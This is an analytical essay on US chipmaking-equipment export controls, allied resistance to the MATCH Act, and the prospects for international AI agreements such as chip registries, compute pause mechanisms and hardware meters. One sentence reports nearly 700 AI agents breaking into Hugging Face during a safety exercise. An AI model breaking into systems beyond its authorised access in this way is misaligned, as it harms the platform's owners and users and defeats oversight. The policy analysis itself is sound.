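China bought a lot of chipmaking equipment while the allies' controls were in force. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei.

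Machines already in China also need maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so. A ban on new sales would leave those 340 machines running. Restricting their maintenance could reduce what China gets from them, so an end to servicing is probably the most valuable concession Washington is asking of its allies.

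The bill would also apply controls to companies, not only to individual factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese firms can buy machines for an older plant and later move them to a more advanced one. A supplier would not detect such a move if it checked only the original delivery address.

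Allied companies make equipment comparable to America's, which is a larger gap in the controls than allies reselling American technology to China. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a supporters' briefing, is less convincing because it warns about such resales, many of which American re-export controls already cover.

European officials reply that their controls work. After a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). His statement doesn't really answer the bill's sponsors, who object mostly to sales that European law allows.

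The existing rules seem to have slowed China down. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that when Chinese companies make advanced chips with DUV machines, only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. An analyst in the same article thought the companies had reached the limit of how small they could make their circuits. This supports the Dutch claim that the current controls have had an effect. But a factory with half the usual yield needs twice as many wafers for the same output, and so more scanners, which explains why the sponsors care about how many scanners China can still buy.

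### What the allies would lose

ASML earned 29.1 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and expects the share to be about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Global Times. Estimates of the MATCH Act's effect on ASML's sales vary. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk, close to all its Chinese sales. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that JPMorgan expected a 10 per cent cut in ASML's 2028 revenue. If China still accounted for 20 per cent of revenue by then, ASML would lose about half its Chinese business.

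Those sales also help pay for research that keeps ASML ahead of Chinese competitors. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of rival technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but figures from the broker Bernstein give his argument some support, showing Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rising from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Their share grew under the narrower controls, so keeping those controls would not stop the growth either.

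Stricter rules on maintenance could also backfire. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese competitor might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. It seems plausible that the competitor could learn to do simple repairs this way, but much less certain that it could build an immersion scanner.

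Either version of the bill could give Chinese buyers eight months or more to stockpile machines before the new controls apply. Both versions require officials to report on what they are doing to prevent stockpiling.

### Agreed, not imposed

Dutch ministers object to American control over Dutch companies as well as to the lost sales. In Beijing on 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the government was focused on stopping the US bill (Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). He said the Netherlands wanted to make its own decisions on export controls. A week later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch government considers the existing agreements sufficient.

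Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at the trade ministers' meeting, where Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own stake because the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML. According to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*, Ireland also expressed support, and a Polish minister urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

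France went furthest. According to Global Times, President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member faces economic pressure, and his trade minister said "all European Union instruments remain available". Those instruments include a 2023 law that lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion. But the minister also said France would not "react impulsively". Šefčovič had privately urged ministers to keep their criticism quiet to avoid a reaction in Washington, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek newspaper relaying Politico's reporting.

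Japan has been even quieter. According to the same report, Japanese companies and officials left talks in Congress thinking that the sponsors might drop some of the broader provisions. When asked whether he would soften the bill for Europe's industry, Ricketts answered "no". The change to the servicing provision suggests that lawmakers were more flexible than he was, though it is unclear whose lobbying persuaded them.

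European governments were slow to react to the bill because they misjudged who would decide whether it passed. Oikonomikos Tachydromos reported that for months they assumed Trump's transactional approach to chip controls would keep it from passing. A European official said that when they finally complained to the White House, they were told that the bill was Congress's idea and the administration had not wanted it.

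This complicates the argument that transactional bargaining drives allies away. The Europeans preferred a president who might make a deal to a law that left no room for one. Many of the bill's supporters want it because the president has made deals over chips. But Trump's willingness to bargain gave the allies no lasting protection, because an informal expectation about him could not bind Congress.

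Amuse on X argues that Congress should leave the matter to Trump, since a fixed law would limit what he could offer Jetten and what he could demand. It would, but it could also benefit the allies by requiring the United States to keep strict controls on its own equipment. Trump could not then easily sell Applied Materials an exemption that ASML lacked. Allies worried about being the only ones to give up sales might value that guarantee. They would value it more if they had helped to write the law, and if the House version did not expire after five years.

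### A double standard?

The United States approved sales of powerful AI chips to China for a fee, while Congress prepared to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling China the tools that make such chips. An ally could reasonably ask why its companies should give up revenue for a security policy that the United States was making money from.

Washington has a partial answer, because selling chips while withholding lithography scanners is a coherent policy, whatever one thinks of the fee. A chip is useful for only a few years and may keep its buyer dependent on American software, while a scanner can produce chips for decades and helps its owner become independent.

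Congress is also more consistent than the administration. The defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports both bills, wants to send China neither chips nor the equipment to make them. But sales of Nvidia's older H200 might continue while ASML lost customers for even older scanners. In public statements in late 2026, Dutch and EU leaders objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. That objection is safer for them because it would still apply if the United States stopped all chip sales to China.

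### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as an alliance to secure the supply of everything AI hardware needs, from raw materials to finished chips. Japan and South Korea belong to it, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) also lists Germany and Greece as members and reports that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were about to join.

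Members sign a legally non-binding declaration that they will work together on supply chains, investment and technology standards. They may also coordinate export controls, but they don't have to adopt any particular control or pay into a common budget. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals.

Joining therefore required little of the Netherlands, and it offered Dutch companies research partnerships and investment. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said it would strengthen the country's trading position. He announced it on a visit to Washington, where he also lobbied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick against the MATCH Act. The timing was useful, since Lutnick had told ASML the week before that one of its EUV machines might have reached China, which the company denied. Membership let the Dutch show support for the alliance while opposing the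 bill.

The growing membership is some evidence that governments still want to work with the United States on technology. It is much weaker evidence of compliance with American controls, because most of the new members make little or no chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch signature did not settle the dispute over the Netherlands, whose machines matter most.

### What the allies have done

No ally has loosened its controls in response to Washington's bargaining, as far as public reports show. Changes have tightened them instead. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection equipment to its list in April 2025, after Trump returned to office. The EU's latest additions to its list, which include chipmaking equipment, took effect ten days before its trade ministers criticised the MATCH Act.

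The allies' main refusal is on servicing, where the Netherlands and Japan still allow maintenance that American companies may not provide. According to ChinaTalk, Washington gave both governments more time to match its stricter rules, and many in Congress think they have had long enough. The two governments have failed to extend the regime rather than retreated from it, and the gap predates the second Trump administration.

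There is also little sign that ASML or the Japanese toolmakers are removing American parts from their machines. Doing so would be difficult for ASML, because its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its scanners. A Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes rival light sources for DUV machines, but there is no alternative for EUV machines. The bill's broad definition would further reduce the incentive to remove American parts, since a redesigned machine would probably still contain chips that brought it under American law.

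The absence of redesigns after two years is weak evidence of loyalty, because a new scanner takes many years to develop and a company that had started planning one without American parts would have good reason to keep quiet. European governments are preparing to depend less on others in general. On 2 December, the Netherlands and France helped host the first summit of the Tech Creators Coalition, an initiative of ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other companies meant to produce new European investment projects.

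The United States is also limited in what it can do to ASML, because American chipmakers such as Intel need its machines. In the gas pipeline dispute of 1982, Washington barred European companies, including turbine makers, from American technology and then backed down. A similar ban on ASML would quickly hurt American factories. But ASML depends on American parts and customers far more than the turbine makers' governments did, and the Dutch government has not told it to ignore American law.

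If the bill passes, the Netherlands could adopt most of the American limits itself and keep control of licensing, as it did on a smaller scale in 2024. That would look like compliance, though the government would be acting under a threat it had publicly rejected. Sjoerdsma has said instead that a joint European response would be important. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026), Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress on 4 December and planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

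## Which AI agreements would survive a bargaining United States?

Governments have agreed on much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or trade. No treaty limits how powerful an AI model a country may train, and no international inspectors visit data centres. The main arrangements so far are a network of government institutes that test AI models, a series of summits, the EU's AI Act, and a new dialogue between the United States and China. Researchers have proposed much stronger agreements, most of which rely on American control of advanced chips.

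### Testing institutes and summits

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes after Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks. By the end of 2024 they had formed a network with Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the EU and others. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the institutes to agree on the best testing methods and apply them at home, gradually turning them into international standards.

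The network needs the United States mainly for access to models, because most of the leading developers are American companies. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Britain's institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers and has no legal right to do so. Other governments could hire more testers, but they couldn't replace the access if the companies withdrew it, whether by their own choice or at Washington's request.

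The network of AI safety institutes has so far survived a change in American attitudes. In 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain took over as coordinator. Members have made few commitments, so the network is easy to keep going and Washington has little to renegotiate.

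Belfield expected governments to settle the political questions at the summits. In Seoul in May 2024, governments said they hoped to have proposals on thresholds of severe risk ready for the next summit, in Paris. But in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats his speech as typical of American policy. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, and the governments did not agree on any thresholds.

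The AI summits look like a case of hollowing out, because governments still meet but have largely dropped the plan to agree on limits. American policy was only part of the reason, since France had already widened the agenda to include jobs, culture and public-interest AI before Trump returned to office. The summits can continue without Washington because each host provides the staff, and India held the next one in February 2026.

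### A law outside American control

The EU's AI Act depends least on Washington. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaching them.

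The United States can still put pressure on the EU, because most of the companies concerned are American. According to Abiri, the administration has pressed allies to loosen their rules and threatened to leave international AI agreements. The EU accepted higher American tariffs in 2025 without retaliating, and it might also give way on AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring.

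But some European companies also disliked the rules. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16 per cent were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. The Commission could well have proposed the delay without American pressure.

The EU's legal basis for its rules is stronger than its ability to check compliance. According to Ansari, neither the EU, Britain nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify developers' claims about how much computing power they used. The computing power used to train leading models has also doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many ordinary models. The Commission can raise the threshold itself, but it would need American cooperation to inspect a data centre in Texas.

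### A hotline tied to a trade deal

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The package included plans to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and to work further on American shortages of rare earths. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

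In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

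That understanding is wider than the one President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi said, more generally, that the two countries should keep AI under human control. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

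The incident channel is the more promising part. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, Beijing would badly want to know whether it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

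No other state could replace the United States or China in their talks on AI, so the channel will last only as long as both governments want it. The record is discouraging. China suspended several military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never arranged a second round.

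Linking the dialogue to trade gives each side another reason to keep it, but a dispute over tariffs or minerals could then end it. Even so, Beijing has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)), and a warning system requires very little of either government.

### China and the middle powers

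China already has an organisation that could compete with American leadership, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026) in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Serbia, according to the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. No EU country signed, and neither did the United States, Japan, South Korea or India.

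Some WAICO members are keeping their options open. Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes, and Kazakhstan was about to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. Signing the WAICO agreement probably requires little of them, since its published aims are broad, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

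In Heinkelmann-Wild's theory, an alternative leader needs resources and credibility. China has ample resources, including its own leading AI companies. The AI cooperation organisation it established sits outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of a plan Xi had announced in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). China's offer is attractive to developing countries and includes 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

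But China would have much more trouble persuading advanced countries to trust it as a safety regulator, at least until it let outsiders test Chinese models. WAICO is therefore more plausible as a source of training and technology than as a replacement for the testing institutes.

Tran sees an opening for middle powers with strong technology and ties to both the United States and China, such as South Korea, Singapore and India. Even developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer, and the two countries can't verify each other's claims. Trust therefore has to come from audits and certificates, which a third country might provide. Tran compares this with drug regulation, where authorities approve medicines after staged trials without fully understanding how the drugs work.

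Such a certifier would be useful, but it would still need both great powers to open their companies' models and data centres to inspection. Tran also expects these countries to delay commitments and align selectively to protect their access to both sides. That makes sense for them, but it leaves them better suited to brokering agreements than enforcing them, because a country that depends on American chips and Chinese trade is unlikely to declare either government in breach.

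### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield proposed making access to advanced chips a reward for regulating AI. Each member country would require developers to report very large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, and accept independent tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the standards and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, chip-producing countries would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the standards. Belfield took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards.

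The prospect of more chips should still give a country reason to comply after it has received its first ones, because new generations appear so quickly that a country cut off for breaking the rules would fall behind within a few years. The agreement would also need few active participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain.

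Belfield would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which could initially rely on reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Random audits would then check whether the chips were where their owners claimed. Later chips would contain security features, such as a way of confirming their location. Producers would not refuse chips to countries outside the agency until the last stage.

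This plan depends on the United States turning down buyers who don't qualify. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the chip controls had strong support from both American parties, and he expected the controls to continue. The main risks he discussed were smuggling, resentment among countries that failed to qualify, and tension with China. He argued that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips by proving it had proper safeguards. The United States has since offered China access to some chips for a fee, which makes China's incentive to prove this much weaker.

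### The power to stop a training run

Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and want governments to be able to halt any training run above an agreed size, using what they call a "Compute Pause Button". It would combine limits built into chips, a global system for tracking the chips, and laws on exports and production. They argue that the scheme is liable to collapse if any of the three is missing. An expert panel would revise the size limit as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

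A global pause would require more of the United States than the Secure Chips Agreement does, because Washington would have to stop its own companies as well as refuse sales to others. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, so his administration is unlikely to accept that. A later administration might, particularly after a serious accident.

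Chips that can be switched off remotely create another problem. One method, Belfield explains, is to add a processor that needs a regular digital certificate, without which the chip slows down or stops. If Washington alone issued the certificates, it could shut down an ally's data centre during a trade dispute. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments that foresee such a threat subsidise an alternative. Countries might therefore buy chips without the hardware that makes a pause enforceable.

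Hardware could also verify compliance without controlling it. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In tests with cooperative operators, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer who disguises the work.

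Readings from a meter inside the chip would be harder to falsify. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1 per cent of the transistors on Nvidia's H100. Once the chip had used up its allowance of calculations, it would need a licence to continue. Nvidia's chips already contain counters, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware.

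Developing a secure meter could take 18 months to 4 years, and replacing enough older chips another 4 years. If work began in 2026, meters would cover most of the world's computing power only between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then. American policy affects how soon that happens, because each interruption in sales gives China another reason to build its own chips, which would not contain an American meter.

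Ansari thinks it would be enough for the meters to show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, even if they could be broken. But inspectors would need to enter a data centre to check them, and the host government could keep them out, as Iran's has done. A location check is harder to block. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a coded message within 10 milliseconds can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner could disconnect the chip, but that would be suspicious.

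### When the sponsor sells to a non-member

Suppose the United States sponsors a chips-for-safety agreement and ten other countries join. The numbers here are invented. Each of the ten gains 50 a year from access to American chips, after paying for them, and spends 20 on regulation. Each also gains 15 from the agreement's protection, because countries without safeguards can't train the most dangerous models. A member that left would lose the chips but keep the protection as long as the others stayed.

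Washington then sells the same chips to a large non-member and takes 25 per cent of the price. The non-member trains powerful models without safeguards, and each member's protection falls from 15 to 5. Complying is now worth 35 a year instead of 45. A member that left would lose access to the chips and have only 5, so it stays, but it gets much less of the safety that the agreement was meant to provide.

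The agreement is in more danger if members can get the same exemption. Suppose each member buys 40 worth of chips a year. A 25 per cent fee would then cost it 10, half what it spends on regulation.

| Member's choice | Before the sale | After the sale, if members can't buy an exemption | After the sale, if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Leave | 15 | 5 | 45 |

A member should leave only if it thinks its chance of getting an exemption is above 75 per cent. Most small countries would probably stay, but a country with minerals or a military base that Washington wants might reasonably think its chances were better. If several left, the protection would fall further for everyone.

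The sale can also benefit the United States while leaving the group as a whole worse off. If the non-member buys chips worth 160, Washington collects a fee of 40 and loses 10 in protection, for a net gain of 30. The ten other members lose 100 between them and get no share of the fee.

The actual sales of H200 chips to China were a milder case, because the H200 was no longer among Nvidia's best chips. An agreement limited to the most advanced chips, like the one Belfield proposes, might not have forbidden them.

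### Remedies and their costs

A bargaining sponsor can let members down by withholding chips from those that have complied, or by selling chips to countries that haven't. Some remedies for one problem make the other worse.

| Remedy | What it guards against | Main cost | How Washington could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned equipment and digital keys | One state switching off chips or hiding data | Slower decisions and a risk of exposing secrets | Have American companies build chips without the joint lock |
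| Funding from several states | A sudden budget cut | Other members pay more | Use its control of chips, not money |
| Legal limits on waivers | A sale to a non-member | Less for the president to offer in a crisis | Decline to enforce the law, or get Congress to amend it |
| Several chip suppliers | Washington withholding chips | Years of investment, and more potential sellers to non-members | Restrict the suppliers' use of American technology |
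| Automatic consequences | A breach nobody wants to punish | Great damage from a small breach or false alarm | Refuse to accept the consequence |

Shared funding is the easiest to arrange. An AI agency that cost as much as the IAEA's nuclear verification, about €172 million a year, would lose €43 million if a member paying a quarter of the budget stopped. If no member paid more than a tenth, the agency would lose at most about €17 million from one withdrawal, which a modest reserve could cover. Governments should share funding this way, although it would not prevent chip sales.

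Joint ownership would make remote controls on chips easier for allies to accept. Five governments could each hold part of a digital key, and the chips could require any three parts before accepting a new certificate. No government could then shut down a data centre or approve a forbidden training run alone. Belfield includes this kind of multiparty control among the chip features he suggests. The governments would have to agree quickly in an emergency, and three of them could still act together against a fourth. But sharing the key would remove much of an ally's reason to fear American chips with a remote lock, and I would be surprised if allies accepted such a lock on any other terms.

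Congress could require its own approval before the president let a non-member buy controlled chips. The AI Overwatch Act's temporary ban on some chip sales to China already follows part of this approach. An approval requirement would reassure members, but it could also prevent a good bargain, for example if China offered to admit inspectors in exchange for chips. An exception for countries that pass the agency's inspection would allow that bargain. The law would still need an administration willing to enforce it, and members abroad could not easily sue in an American court.

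With more suppliers, members could buy chips elsewhere if Washington cut them off. Clayton and colleagues estimate that even a small alternative can greatly reduce a dominant state's leverage. But every supplier would also have to refuse buyers outside the agreement. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of selling to a non-member in a given year, the chance that nobody sells is 90 per cent with one supplier, 73 per cent with three and 59 per cent with five. An agreement that rewards members with chips therefore needs supply to stay concentrated, which is also why it depends so heavily on Washington.

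Automatic consequences could deter the sponsor from breaking the agreement. In the example, if Washington had to pay each member 10 for any year in which it sold to a non-member, it would owe 100, far more than its gain of 30. To make the promise to pay credible, it would have to leave a deposit with other governments in advance. An administration that objects to foreign limits on American power would probably refuse. The members could instead release themselves from their duties, but they would then lose the remaining protection as well.

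A sceptic could object that none of these designs binds a state that controls the chips, because Washington has to consent to most of them and can later break its word. I think this is largely right about a government determined to leave or sell, though the United States isn't the only country with a chokepoint. If Washington broke the agreement, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan its chips. But Taiwan relies on American protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, so both governments would hesitate to do this.

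Good design can still make a breach more damaging to the state that commits it and easier to detect. As in the earlier example based on Axelrod's game, partners can tolerate a greater risk of a sale if they expect to learn of it in time to stop complying. A registry that quickly reported every large shipment to all members would help preserve cooperation even if it could not stop a sale.

### A bargain between two governments

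A direct agreement between Washington and Beijing might achieve more than a broad regime. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so the two governments could restrain nearly all the developers that matter most. Each could punish the other, the United States by restricting chips and China by restricting minerals. Retaliation also works better between two parties than in a group, where it hurts members that have kept the rules. An American administration that dislikes international organisations has already agreed to talk to China about AI testing and incidents.

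Abiri offers another reason why the United States and China might both accept limits. The performance gap between their systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that neither side can count on a lasting lead. If an advantage disappears that quickly, a government gives up less by agreeing to slow down. But the same speed would allow companies in other countries to catch up, and a deal between two governments would not cover them.

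Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, raised the strongest practical objection when he told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the United States and China could agree on (VOA). The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to think it can catch up, so both have reason to resist limits. They also lack a reliable way to measure each other's training runs, and secure chip meters are years away. For now, they could exchange warnings and testing methods, and perhaps notify each other of very large training runs, much as Russia and the United States used to report missile movements.

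A direct deal between the United States and China could also harm existing regimes. China would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for accepting limits on AI. Dutch and Japanese companies, which gave up sales to support those controls, would have no say in the exchange. Washington could consult their governments first, but that would bring back some of the slow negotiation that a direct deal is supposed to avoid.

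The two approaches can also follow one another. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after settling their main differences privately. Other countries then negotiated changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and most eventually joined. Washington and Moscow had a strong shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. Countries that want AI themselves would resist a similar plan from the United States and China. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua.
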